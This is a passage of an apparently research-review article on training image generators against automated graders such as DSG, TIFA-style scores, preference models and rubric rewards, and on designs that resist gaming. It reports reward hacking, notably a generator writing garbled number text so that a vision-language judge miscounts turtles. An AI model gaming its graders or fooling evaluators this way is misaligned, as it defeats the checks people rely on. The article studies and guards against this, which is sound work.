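*VisualPrompter* (2025) uses DSG both to find what is wrong with an image and to measure the improvement. It defends this by citing DSG's accuracy, including 82.6% on questions about which objects are present, but that figure comes from images that nobody had optimized against DSG. Even at that accuracy, about one answer in six is wrong, and a rewriter that keeps going until every answer is "yes" will tend to stop at prompts where DSG wrongly answers "yes".

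## Generators trained against a score

Selecting images and rewriting prompts leave the generator as it was. Training changes the generator itself, which can make rare errors common.

### How training changes a generator

Most of the studies below use reinforcement learning, which repeats four steps many times:

1. The generator makes several images for the same prompt.
2. The score grades each image.
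3. The software compares each grade with the average for the group.
4. The software adjusts the generator so that it becomes more likely to produce images like the above-average ones and less likely to produce images like the rest.

The last step works because a generator builds an image through many small random choices. A diffusion generator starts from noise and removes it in steps, and for training it adds a little fresh noise at each step. The software can calculate how probable each step was and which changes to the generator would make it more or less probable. The same idea applies to generators such as Janus-Pro, which build an image patch by patch, much as a language model writes word by word.

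Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, brought a common way of comparing grades from language models to a recent type of image generator. Each image gets an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for image *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Suppose a generator makes four images of a black dog chasing a white cat, and DSG is the reward. One image lacks the dog and scores 0.4, two show the chase reversed and score 0.8, and one is faithful and scores 1. The average is 0.75, so the advantages are −1.61, +0.23, +0.23 and +1.15. Training increases the likelihood of the faithful image most, but it also makes the reversed chase slightly more likely, because 0.8 is above average. If the answering model missed the reversal in one image, that image would get the same reward as the faithful one.

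The formula does not account for how large the gaps between grades are. Scores of 0.9004, 0.9008, 0.9008 and 0.9010 would give the same four advantages. Gaps this small mean very little, since Zhang and Wan shifted VQAScore by an average of 0.0044 with invisible changes to the pixels. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) attributes some reward hacking to the way training turns tiny differences into large updates once all the images in a group score about the same.

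Many methods also penalize the generator for moving away from its original version. They maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where *π*_θ is the generator in training, *π*_ref is the original and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. *D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of distance behind Gao and colleagues' curves for language models. For the generators that Liu and colleagues trained, it has a simple form. At each step, the software takes the squared difference between what the two versions would do next and divides it by twice the variance of the added noise. The penalty makes no distinction between good changes and bad ones. It holds back gaming only by holding back change in general.

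### DDPO: rewarding a description of the image

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) introduced the DDPO method in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* and applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4. For one reward, they asked the vision-language model LLaVA "what is happening in this image?" and measured how close its answer was in meaning to the prompt. Like TIFA and VQAScore, this reward depends on how a vision-language model interprets the image, though it has no list of yes/no questions.

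Each prompt combined one of 45 animals with one of three activities: riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. The sample images matched the prompts much better as training went on. The original generator had never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on this prompt alone would have given it nothing to learn from. Its images for the prompt improved anyway, which Black and colleagues attribute to learning from the other prompts. The improvement also carried over to animals and everyday objects outside the training prompts, and even to a new activity, taking an exam. The evidence is sample images and the reward itself, not human ratings, but the dolphin images show that the generator did learn something.

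The images also became more like cartoons, although the prompts didn't specify that style. Black and colleagues suggest that most pictures of animals doing human activities in the generator's original training data may have been cartoons, or that simple cartoons may be easier for LLaVA to recognize. If the second explanation is right, training adapted the generator to the model grading it, though a cartoon of a dolphin on a bike is still faithful to the prompt.

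Training went worse when the prompts asked for a number of animals. The generator learned to write something like the number instead of drawing the right count. In one image, the letters "sixx ttutttas" appear above eight turtles. The text led LLaVA to identify six turtles, so the image earned a high reward despite the wrong count. Black and colleagues call this a typographic attack. They don't report how often it happened, but it is one of the clearest cases of a generator gaming a vision-language model.

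The letter-like shapes that Stable Diffusion learned to draw under DDPO resemble the clock with "4:45" written on its face, but the search that produced the clock used the grader's gradients. DDPO used only the final reward, so Stable Diffusion must occasionally have drawn such shapes before it was rewarded for them. The written instructions that fooled the judges in Hwang and colleagues' study are therefore a more realistic danger than they might seem.

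Black and colleagues used no distance penalty. To produce the samples they show, they inspected the saved versions of each generator and picked the last one before it began to deteriorate. Their samples therefore don't show the deterioration, and someone who watched only the reward would not have known when to stop.

### DreamSync: keeping only the images that pass

The most reassuring results come from a gentler kind of training. Sun, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSync*, a paper that shares an author with TIFA, used a TIFA-style score to choose images and then trained the generator on its own best work:

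1. A language model wrote 28,250 prompts, with an average of 8.5 questions each.
2. The generator made eight images for each prompt it received.
3. BLIP-2 answered the questions about each image, and another model rated how attractive the image was.
4. Images had to score above 0.9 for faithfulness and above 0.6 for attractiveness. If several passed, only the most attractive one stayed.
5. The generator trained on these images, and the process started again, for three rounds in all.

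If a prompt has nine questions or fewer, one wrong answer puts the image below the 0.9 threshold. The reversed chase, which gets partial credit in the reinforcement learning example above, would get no credit here unless BLIP-2 failed to detect the reversal.

The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion XL.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TIFA, answered by BLIP-2 (as in training) | 83.5% | 85.2% |
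| TIFA, answered by PaLI | 90.1% | 92.0% |
| DSG, answered by PaLI | 83.4% | 86.3% |
| DSG's questions, answered by people | 70.9% | 74.3% |

The gain did not shrink when PaLI or people answered the questions instead of BLIP-2. It should have shrunk if the generator had mainly learned to exploit BLIP-2, so most of the improvement is probably real. Three people answered the questions for each of DSG's 1,060 prompts, which makes this the best human evidence on training against a question-answering score. But the raters answered DSG's questions rather than judging the images freely, so their answers can't reveal flaws in the questions.

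A smaller study in the same paper found no improvement. For each of 200 prompts, three of the researchers compared images from before and after training, without knowing which was which, and judged which matched the prompt better. With ties counted as half a point each, the trained generator got 50.08 points out of 100 and the original got 49.92. All three agreed on only 42.5% of the prompts, and for most prompts they couldn't tell which image was better.

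The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Each prompt had about eight questions, so the 3.4-point gain is real but small, at roughly one more correct detail in every four images. People asked about that detail will notice it, but people comparing whole images may well miss it.

In *DreamSync*, filtering for faithfulness didn't make the images less attractive on average. After one round with only the question-based filter, the automatic rating for attractiveness rose from 60.9 to 61.9. The paper does show a few images that lost shadows or fine texture. Choosing among eight images for three rounds is mild optimization, so the result may not hold for thousands of steps of reinforcement learning.

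### T2I-R1: better scores and less attractive images

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-R1*, trained Janus-Pro-7B by reinforcement learning on several rewards, alone and in combination. One was a decomposition score. For the prompt "a red dog and a yellow cat", the software asks the question-answering model GIT "a red dog?" and "a yellow cat?". The reward is the average share of probability that goes to "Yes":

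$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{P_i(\text{Yes})}{P_i(\text{Yes}) + P_i(\text{No})}$$

*K* is the number of objects. This score is close to Soft-TIFA, except that each question covers an object and its attributes, and no question covers the relation between objects. In the running example, GIT would answer questions about a black dog and a white cat but none about the chase, so even a perfect answering model would give full marks to an image with the chase reversed.

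Jiang and colleagues tested the generators on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of prompts about attributes and relations. Eight graduate students also ranked images from four of the trained generators by attractiveness alone. First place earned 3 points and last place none. The table leaves out one of these four, which was trained on a different single reward.

| Reward | Colour | Position | Complex prompts | Visual appeal (0–3) |
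|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.636 | 0.206 | 0.356 | not ranked |
| Question answering | 0.817 | 0.297 | 0.405 | 0.218 |
| Preference and detector | 0.821 | 0.319 | 0.401 | 1.942 |
| Preference, detector and question answering | 0.813 | 0.338 | 0.399 | 2.063 |

Of all the rewards, the question-answering reward gave the best result on complex prompts but by far the least attractive images. With an average of 0.218, its images came last at least 78% of the time. Someone choosing a generator by T2I-CompBench results alone could have picked the one trained on this reward.

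This isn't necessarily a case of gaming faithfulness, since the students ignored the prompt. The ranking also left out the original generator, so the study doesn't establish that training made the images uglier. It does show that rewards with similar benchmark results can lead to very different images.

The benchmark gains also need some caution. Some of the training prompts came from T2I-CompBench's own training set, and the benchmark grades colour, shape and texture by asking BLIP questions, so mistakes that GIT and BLIP share would count as progress. The score for relations such as chasing barely changed, from 0.3085 to 0.3088. The reward included no questions about relations, but that may not be the reason, because this score changed little with any of the other rewards either.

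Jiang and colleagues think that using several rewards protects a generator from overfitting to one. That may be right, but a preference model trained on people's choices is likely to improve visual appeal anyway. The fourth-ranked generator trained on a single reward, with no preference model, and still got 1.775 points. (The paper's table and appendix disagree on whether that reward was the object detector or a vision-language model that judges the whole prompt.) So the problem is probably less the use of a single reward than something about the question-answering reward, such as its answering model.

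The final version of T2I-R1 uses the three combined rewards and also has the generator write a plan of the image before drawing it. On GenAI-Bench, which is normally scored with VQAScore, its results rose from 0.84 to 0.88 on basic prompts and from 0.65 to 0.73 on advanced ones. Negation improved from 0.48 to 0.60. These results are a useful outside check because VQAScore wasn't one of the rewards, though the written plan accounts for part of the improvement. Jiang and colleagues also found that a measure of the variety among ten images for one prompt rose from 7.0 to 8.2 when they trained the generator with the plan, and fell to 6.3 when they trained it without.

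### Training on GenEval 2

Both Li, Chen and colleagues and Wu and colleagues trained generators on prompts like those in GenEval 2 but did not use its score as the reward. Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used that score as the reward in *Flow-DPPO*. GenEval 2's score is Soft-TIFA, so the reward was presumably Soft-TIFA or something close to it. They generated 20,000 training prompts from the benchmark's templates and tested on its 800 official prompts.

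With GenEval 2 as the only reward, Liu and colleagues' training method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 12.4 to 56.6, FLUX.2-klein-9B's from 25.4 to 84.5 and FLUX.1-dev's from 23.3 to 87.8. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the best generator without prompt rewriting in Kamath and colleagues' study, scored 44.6.

It is hard to know how much more faithful the images became. Kamath and colleagues found that Soft-TIFA's answering model gives low scores to many actions, such as chasing, that people consider correct. A generator that averages 87.8 has probably learned to draw actions in a way that the model scores highly. It may draw them more clearly, which would be a real improvement, or it may use poses that score well but look wrong to people. Human ratings of the trained generators' images would settle this, but Ping and colleagues tracked the training with automatic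 scores.

On a separate set of prompts, PickScore, HPSv2 (a version of HPS) and a CLIP score rose at first and then fell as training continued, while the GenEval 2 score kept improving. Gao and colleagues' gold reward for language models rose and fell in the same way. These three measures are imperfect and reflect general appeal more than faithfulness, but the sample images also visibly lost quality.

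The damage was smaller when the generator stayed closer to its original version. Ping and colleagues' method measures how far each update has moved the generator and, past a limit, blocks changes that would move it further. On FLUX.2-klein-9B, this left the trained generator less than a quarter as far from the original as the standard method did, by the divergence measure, and its scores on the separate prompts fell less. Despite this limit, it reached a higher GenEval 2 score than the standard method.

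### Hong and colleagues: what the rewards overlook

The most detailed study of how image generators game their rewards comes from Hong and colleagues. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, a small version of Janus-Pro, on T2I-R1's prompts for about 3,000 steps. They did this with four reward settings:

- HPS, which predicts human preferences
- Grounding DINO, an object detector
- HPS and Grounding DINO together
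- ORM (output reward model), a vision-language model fine-tuned to answer "Yes" if an image matches the whole prompt perfectly and "No" otherwise

ORM is the most relevant setting here because it works like a single-question score with a specially trained answering model. Training on ORM steadily raised the ORM reward, while the automatic scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality fell. VQAScore, which was not used as a training reward, did not rise consistently in any of the four settings.

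That would be expected if the generator were gaming ORM. Both ORM and VQAScore are computed by asking a model almost the same question, but they use different models, so a real improvement in faithfulness should raise both scores. This does not prove gaming, because VQAScore is also imperfect and may not have reflected a modest improvement.

Hong and colleagues also report evidence in the other direction. They tested the trained generators on WISE, a benchmark of 1,000 prompts that require some knowledge of the world. For example, the image for "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should show mooncakes. GPT-4o judged how consistent the images were with the prompts. Training on ORM raised the average consistency score by about a third, from 0.242 to 0.321, on prompts quite unlike the training prompts. GPT-4o also rated the images as more realistic after training, with the average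 rising from 0.355 to 0.475.

With the larger Janus-Pro-7B, the same reward raised consistency only from 0.434 to 0.442, and HPS lowered it to 0.416. The weaker generator may have had more room to improve. On EvalAlign, which checks whether an image's contents are plausible, ORM lowered the smaller generator's result slightly, from 0.764 to 0.756. Models produce all these scores, so the conflict between the flat VQAScore and the rising WISE results can't be settled without human ratings of the trained generators.

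The generator drew simpler scenes with the requested objects in the centre when ORM or the detector was the reward, and made the colours too strong when HPS was the reward. Every setting also produced distorted objects, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

To find out why the rewards didn't prevent this, Hong and colleagues put together 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair came from the same prompt, but only one had visible distortions. They checked which image each reward scored higher, counting a tie as half a correct answer.

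| Reward | Preferred the clean image | Tie | Preferred the distorted image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

ORM gave both images the same score in 149 of the 202 pairs. For a pure faithfulness score, a tie is often correct, since a bird with a deformed wing can still be above a pair of scissors, as the prompt asks. In the other 53 pairs, ORM scored the clean image higher 39 times. It therefore doesn't favor distorted images in general, but it gives the generator little incentive to avoid them when training disturbs how it draws.

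Some of the ties also come from the model's confidence. In two of the pairs that Hong and colleagues print, ORM's probability of "Yes" was exactly 1 for both images, and in another it was 0 for both. Probabilities this extreme don't give training the finer information they are meant to provide.

### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues' remedy is to add a second reward, ArtifactReward, that measures only distortion. They ask Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They started with a plain question and had software rewrite it repeatedly, using about 200 labelled images to find wording that separated clean images from distorted ones. The final wording includes an instruction to ignore intentional artistic styles.

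This simple approach reached 80% accuracy on the 202 pairs, far above any existing reward. It still ranked the distorted image higher in 39 pairs, which leaves many errors for a generator to exploit.

Adding it to the other rewards helped in every setting. These are GPT-4o's WISE ratings for Janus-Pro-1B:

| Reward | Consistency | Consistency with ArtifactReward | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward |
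|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | – | 0.355 | – |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.452 | 0.576 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.315 | 0.410 | 0.555 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.334 | 0.475 | 0.560 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.334 | 0.481 | 0.577 |

Realism improved much more than consistency with the prompt. This makes sense because ArtifactReward doesn't take the prompt as input, so it can't detect when the wrong animal is doing the chasing. It helps maintain the image's visual quality, but faithfulness still depends on the other reward, including its errors. Aesthetic ratings also fell somewhat for the generators trained with HPS, probably because their colours became less extreme.

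ArtifactReward is a yes/no question to a vision-language model, so a generator could eventually learn to game it too. The results above suggest that any such gaming had not cancelled out the benefit by the end of training, at least as measured by GPT-4o.

### Training on an object detector's score

The direct evidence on question-answering rewards is thin and comes mainly from four experiments: the filtering in *DreamSync*, the question-answering reward in *T2I-R1*, the training on GenEval 2, and Hong and colleagues' ORM setting. None of them used DSG or VQAScore itself as the reward, and only *DreamSync* had people judge the trained generator's faithfulness. Some newer designs, such as AutoRubric-T2I and confidence-aware rewards, are intended to make the reward harder to exploit. The studies that follow used other kinds of reward, so they apply to question-answering scores only by analogy.

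Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the original GenEval, which relies on an object detector. The model's GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%. Counting accuracy rose from 50% to 95%, and position accuracy from 24% to 99%.

Much of the improvement carried over to other tests. The generator trained on 60 kinds of object, and its score on 20 other kinds rose from 64% to 90%. It was trained to draw two to four objects, but its accuracy on five or six also rose, from 13% to 48%. On T2I-CompBench++, which has different objects and relations, the score for two-dimensional position rose from 0.285 to 0.545 and for number of objects from 0.593 to 0.675. The texture score fell slightly, from 0.734 to 0.724.

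These results come from automatic scoring, but they fit Bhatnagar's human ratings, which favoured a GenEval-trained version of the same generator over images picked from 16 attempts by the version without that training. Training on a flawed score can make a generator more faithful. It helps that an image with the wrong number of objects is fairly unlikely to pass a detector, and that the original generator had a lot of room to improve at positioning objects.

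Liu and colleagues also trained with and without the distance penalty, which shows its effect most clearly. They measured image quality on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts not used in training.

| | GenEval | Image quality (DeQA) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Trained without the penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Trained with the penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |

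The versions trained with and without the penalty reached the same GenEval score, but the one without it produced much worse images. A high score therefore did not require a loss of quality. Many different images can pass the detector's checks, including ugly ones, and the penalty steers training towards those closest to the images the generator already produces.

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty does anything that stopping training earlier wouldn't. Black and colleagues suggested it might not, citing Gao and colleagues' work on language models. Liu and colleagues found that it did, because the penalized generator took longer to train but eventually reached the full reward and kept its image quality. They still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

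The penalty strongly discourages images that the original generator rarely produced, such as distorted ones, but it does little to stop a common mistake from becoming slightly more common. If the original generator already reverses who is chasing whom in half its images, and the answering model sometimes misses the error, training can increase the share of those images while keeping the penalty small. The penalty will therefore probably do more to preserve how the images look than to keep them faithful to the prompt.

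### Training on preference scores

Generators fail most dramatically when trained against scores that predict human preferences. *Pref-GRPO* reports that with HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising, but the images collapsed after about 160 steps and their colours became extremely saturated. With another preference model, UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnatural dark style. Hong and colleagues show only the first 1,200 steps of their HPS training, because the other measures collapsed soon after.

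When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore, the distance penalty preserved the images' variety. Without it, the images kept their quality, but different starting noise led to nearly identical pictures in one style, which makes generating several images and picking the best almost pointless.

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports that training on PickScore tends to sacrifice image quality, and that a reward for legible text slightly harms aesthetics. The paper's method uses an adversarial reward to counter these biases. In human comparisons, the method won 70% of the time on image quality in the PickScore setting and 85.3% on aesthetics in the text setting.

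A question-answering score doesn't directly favour saturated colours or dark images, so a generator trained on one may not produce these distortions. The turtles under "sixx ttutttas" are a better guide to what a generator can learn from a vision-language model's mistakes, and an aesthetic score would not necessarily detect this kind of failure.

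## What makes an automated grader harder to game

Black and colleagues' generator, which wrote "sixx ttutttas" above its turtles, was rewarded based on one model's description of the image, and nothing else checked the number of turtles. Researchers have since designed graders that should be harder to game under optimization, but most fix one weakness and leave others, and few studies had people judge the images afterwards.

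### Covering the whole prompt

A generator can ignore any detail that no question covers. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of questions matters. They used 310 long prompts from Arena, a public website where users vote between images from two anonymous generators. Gemini 3 Pro wrote one set of questions for each prompt and GPT-5.4 wrote another. A single model then answered both sets for images from 11 generators.

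No generator moved by more than one place in the ranking. But the two sets of scores for the 11 images of a given prompt had an average correlation of only 0.67. The choice of questions therefore matters more for selection and training, which compare images of the same prompt, than for ranking generators.

Every generator also scored 5 to 9 points lower with GPT-5.4's longer list of questions, probably because the list covered more details that generators often miss. A generator trained on the shorter list could neglect those details without lowering its score on that list. Ban and colleagues attribute the drop to the longer list giving each generator more to satisfy, but a longer list doesn't by itself lower the share of "yes" answers.

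They also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore combined with questions about each prompt. In a second run, they replaced those questions with 15 general ones that were the same for every prompt. Gemini 3 Flash preferred the second generator's images in 46.6% of comparisons, so the prompt-specific questions helped slightly.

Questions that cover everything in the prompt still miss what the generator adds. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* gives an example from a generator trained with Ban and colleagues' reward. The prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The paper suggests that such extra objects make the requested ones easier to recognize, which would help the generator get a "yes".

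### Questions whose right answer is "no"

To discourage such additions, the same paper adds questions about unrequested content, such as whether the image is free of prominent objects that the prompt didn't ask for. These questions apply only to strict prompts, which leave little room for additions. A looser prompt like "cat in red moccasins" leaves the generator free to invent a setting.

The researchers trained FLUX.2-dev, an openly available image generator, and had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare images from the trained version with images from the original. They ran the experiment with two preference models, PickScore and one trained on about five million Arena votes.

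| Questions about unrequested content | Wins with the Arena model | Wins with PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| On every prompt | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| On strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% |

With PickScore, the questions hardly helped on strict prompts and did harm when applied everywhere. In one image, they replaced harmless background detail with a flat white field.

"Yes" is still the right answer to all these questions, so an answering model strongly biased toward "yes" would give every image a high score. Asking "Are there objects that the prompt did not request?" and giving credit for "no" would be safer.

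The best test of crediting "no" answers is still Ramos and colleagues' experiment on NegBench, but it used ordinary photographs and captions, not images from a generator trained to raise the score. Balanced questions also don't help catch mistakes about a particular detail, such as which animal is chasing the other.

### Letting one failure decide

With 18 questions, an image that reverses which animal is chasing the other loses less than 6 points out of 100. DSG's dependency rule lowers the score further when an object is missing, but it adds no penalty for the reversed chase because both animals are present. When Ban and colleagues removed this rule from their training reward, the resulting generator won only 45.8% of comparisons against the one trained with it.

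A stricter rule could give credit only when every answer is right, but then a single wrong "no" would fail a perfect image. If the answering model wrongly rejects 5% of correct details, and its errors are independent, a perfect image passes all 18 questions only 40% of the time. Hard prompts would also provide little training signal. If 1% of images pass, 79% of groups of 24 images contain no passing image.

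*RationalRewards* (2026) grades each edited image on several dimensions, including whether the edit follows the instruction and preserves the rest of the picture. If any grade falls below 3.0, the system rewrites the request and generates the image again, so a good grade on one dimension can't make up for a bad one on another.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* gives certain failures a veto. After a first round of training, the researchers examined 205 failures and found two recurring problems. The generator added garbled text, and it drifted towards photorealism even when the prompt asked for another style. They wrote a detector question for each problem. If a detector finds one, the image loses any positive preference reward:

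$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

Here *z* is the preference reward compared with the average, and *v* is 1 if a detector finds a problem and 0 otherwise. The generator gets no bonus for avoiding the problem. When the researchers instead rewarded the generator for passing the detectors, its win rate with the Arena preference model fell from 63.5% to 52.6%. A generator can get that bonus by making a dull image with no text or realistic detail.

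The veto works only for problems that someone has already noticed, and it didn't improve the overall win rate, which was 64.2% without the detectors. It also cancels only the preference reward, so an image that reverses the chase is penalized no more than before.

### Learning the rules from people's choices

In the designs above, software writes new questions for every prompt. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, instead learn one list of rules for all prompts from people's choices between images:

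1. Gemini 3 Flash looks at 256 pairs of images, explains why people preferred one image in each pair, and turns its explanations into general rules.
2. Qwen3-VL-8B checks every image against every rule. The mark is the probability of "yes" when the software asks whether the image satisfies the rule.
3. A regression gives each rule a weight, so that the weighted marks predict people's choices as well as possible. It keeps at most about 20 rules with positive weights.
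4. Gemini studies 16 pairs that the current rules rank wrongly and proposes new rules. The process runs for up to ten rounds, and the software keeps the list that does best on separate pairs.

The regression chooses the weights *w* that minimize

$$\sum_i \log\!\left(1 + e^{-z_i \sum_j w_j \Delta s_{ij}}\right) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

For pair *i*, *z*ᵢ is 1 if people chose the first image and −1 if they chose the second, and Δ*s*ᵢⱼ is the difference between the two images' marks on rule *j*. The first part is small when the weighted marks are higher for the image that people chose. The second part is a penalty that pushes the weights of redundant rules to zero.

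Kao and colleagues illustrate the need for explicit rules with a prompt for a conical chef hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps of training on the preference score HPSv3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew a person the prompt hadn't mentioned, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. The generator trained on the learned rules drew only the hat and the snowball, in the arrangement the prompt described.

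On MMRB2, a set of 1,000 image pairs with expert choices, Qwen3-VL-8B with the learned rules picked the preferred image 62.5% of the time, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3. The reported figure for Qwen3-VL-8B grading images without rules is 26.5%, but most of the gap between its scores with and without rules comes from ties. Counting each tie as half a point raises the 26.5% to 58.0%. Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing from the rules. It scored 70.8% when it compared the two images without them, and 70.8% or 71.4% with them, depending on which data the rules were learned from.

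Training produced clearer gains. This table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two benchmarks that measure how well images follow prompts. AutoRule, an earlier method, also extracts rules but weights them equally. Both sets of rules came from HPSv3's preference data.

| Reward | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
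| None | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| AutoRule | 69.1 | 67.2 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| AutoRubric-T2I | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

Both kinds of rule did better than HPSv3 itself, and the learned weights added less than a point on three of the four tests. Not every skill improved. On TIIF's long prompts, the score for relations between objects fell from 73.5 to 69.8.

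In a human study, 30 graduate students each chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. They chose the image from the generator trained with AutoRubric-T2I 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The reported margin of error of about 4 points treats all 600 votes as independent, but the votes cover only 20 prompts, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Written rules let anyone see what the grader rewards. The list learned from HPSv3's data gives its highest weight, 1.52, to sophisticated lighting and colour. Another rule, with a weight of 0.76, puts atmosphere ahead of correct text and object counts if the image is much more attractive. The rule that all the main subjects must be present gets only 0.10. So Kao and colleagues built a readable model of what people like, and people often forgive unfaithful images. No rule mentions a chase, so a generator could reverse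 who chases whom and lose marks only through general rules about following the prompt.

### Comparing a prompt with its near misses

A high score means little if the grader would score a different prompt just as highly for the same image. In an early attempt to use this, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, introduced TextNorm. A language model writes variations on the prompt that mean something else, and the grader scores the image against all of them:

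$$r^X(x_0, y) = \frac{e^{r(x_0, y)/\tau}}{e^{r(x_0, y)/\tau} + \sum_{j} e^{r(x_j, y)/\tau}}$$

Here *y* is the image, *x*₀ is the real prompt, the *x*ⱼ are the variations, and *τ* controls how strongly small differences affect the new score. Suppose an image scores 0.80 for the black dog chasing the white cat, 0.75 for the reverse and 0.40 for both animals asleep. With *τ* = 0.1, the new score is 0.62. If the reverse scored 0.50, the new score would be 0.94.

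To test this, the researchers built a benchmark called TIA2. It has 550 prompts, each with 50 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and three people labelled every image as good or bad. The researchers calculated accuracy separately for each prompt to avoid pooling easy and hard prompts. They also looked at the five highest-scoring images for each prompt, which matter most when someone selects images by score. The last two columns show average precision, which measures how many of those five were good and how high the good ones ranked.

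| Prompts | PickScore, AUROC | TextNorm, AUROC | PickScore, top five | TextNorm, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 74.7% | 78.8% | 77.9% | 84.1% |
| Counting | 73.1% | 80.7% | 71.1% | 87.7% |
| Two objects | 78.5% | 84.4% | 84.8% | 94.4% |

TextNorm here combines PickScore and ImageReward, which accounts for most of its gain. Across all prompts, comparing with contrasting prompts raised PickScore's AUROC only from 76.4% to 78.0%, and adding ImageReward raised it to 82.2%. When random prompts replaced the near-miss contrasting prompts, AUROC fell to 64.1%. The researchers also adjusted TextNorm's settings on TIA2, so its results on that benchmark may be somewhat inflated.

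Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 30 of the prompts. When they trained the model on its own best-scoring images, people judging faithfulness preferred the TextNorm version about twice as often as the versions trained with PickScore or ImageReward, with similar image quality. Reinforcement learning improved faithfulness even more, but the images looked worse. The researchers suspect this is because the labels they used to tune TextNorm were mainly about faithfulness.

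Neither of the graders in TextNorm answers questions, but its method would also work with VQAScore. The method doesn't help with differences the grader can't detect, though. If the grader can't distinguish who is chasing whom, for example, the right and wrong pictures both score about 0.5. The list of variations can also leave out the mistake that a generator learns to make.

### Detecting distortions

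A pure faithfulness score does not reward a generator for keeping its images attractive, and training on it can make them much less so. When FLUX.2-dev was trained only on questions about the prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash chose its images over the original generator's 36.6% of the time, and GPT-5.4 chose them 36.7% of the time. These figures are for the best of five saved versions. In the sample images, training had washed out detail and removed some of the style and scenery that the prompt specified. Training only on the Arena preference model gave a rate of 50.7%, and combining the two rewards gave 58.9%.

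The complete method, which also includes the veto and averages the weights of two trained generators, raised FLUX.2-dev's rating in live Arena votes from 1,133 to 1,202. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the trained generator would win about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. This is strong human evidence that training can improve a current generator, but the votes measure overall preference, not faithfulness alone.

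A preference model checks for distortions only indirectly, whereas Hong and colleagues' ArtifactReward checks for them directly. *RealGen* (2025) rewards images that detectors of synthetic pictures classify as real, and adds a CLIP-based score to keep the generator following the prompt. But CLIP-based scores are worst at judging the same relations that generators have trouble depicting. Rewarding realism would also be wrong when the prompt is for a cartoon.

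A grader may need a second image to tell whether a style is wrong. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* therefore compares each new image with one that the original generator made from the same prompt, showing the pair in both orders, and checks whether training has made the new image more photorealistic. This catches gradual drift, but not faults that the original generator already had.

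### Ignoring irrelevant changes

If an irrelevant feature of an image raises its score, training on that score can make the feature more common. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues tested for such effects using sets of images that differ mainly in the apparent race or gender of the person shown. VQAScore ranked images of White people above those of Black people when the prompt described the person positively, and below them when the description was negative.

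Another experiment used prompts that didn't mention race or gender and searched for starting noise that raised an image's score. With ImageReward or HPS as the grader, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the images that had shown Black people as showing White people after the search. With ImageReward, it also relabelled more than 39% of the women as men. The classifier makes mistakes, but changes this large show that optimization can alter a major part of the picture that the prompt leaves open.

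Training the grader on altered copies of images should make it less sensitive to small changes. The Arena preference model was trained on images with slightly shifted colours and slight random noise in every pixel. The noise was about as large as the invisible change that moved one of Zhang and Wan's DSG scores by 50 points. The four ablations in the Arena model's paper test other parts of its design, so the benefit of this step is unknown. Training on these altered images also wouldn't help with changes like those that Abdel Magid and colleagues found, which are much larger than the noise.

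### Replacing or retraining the answering model

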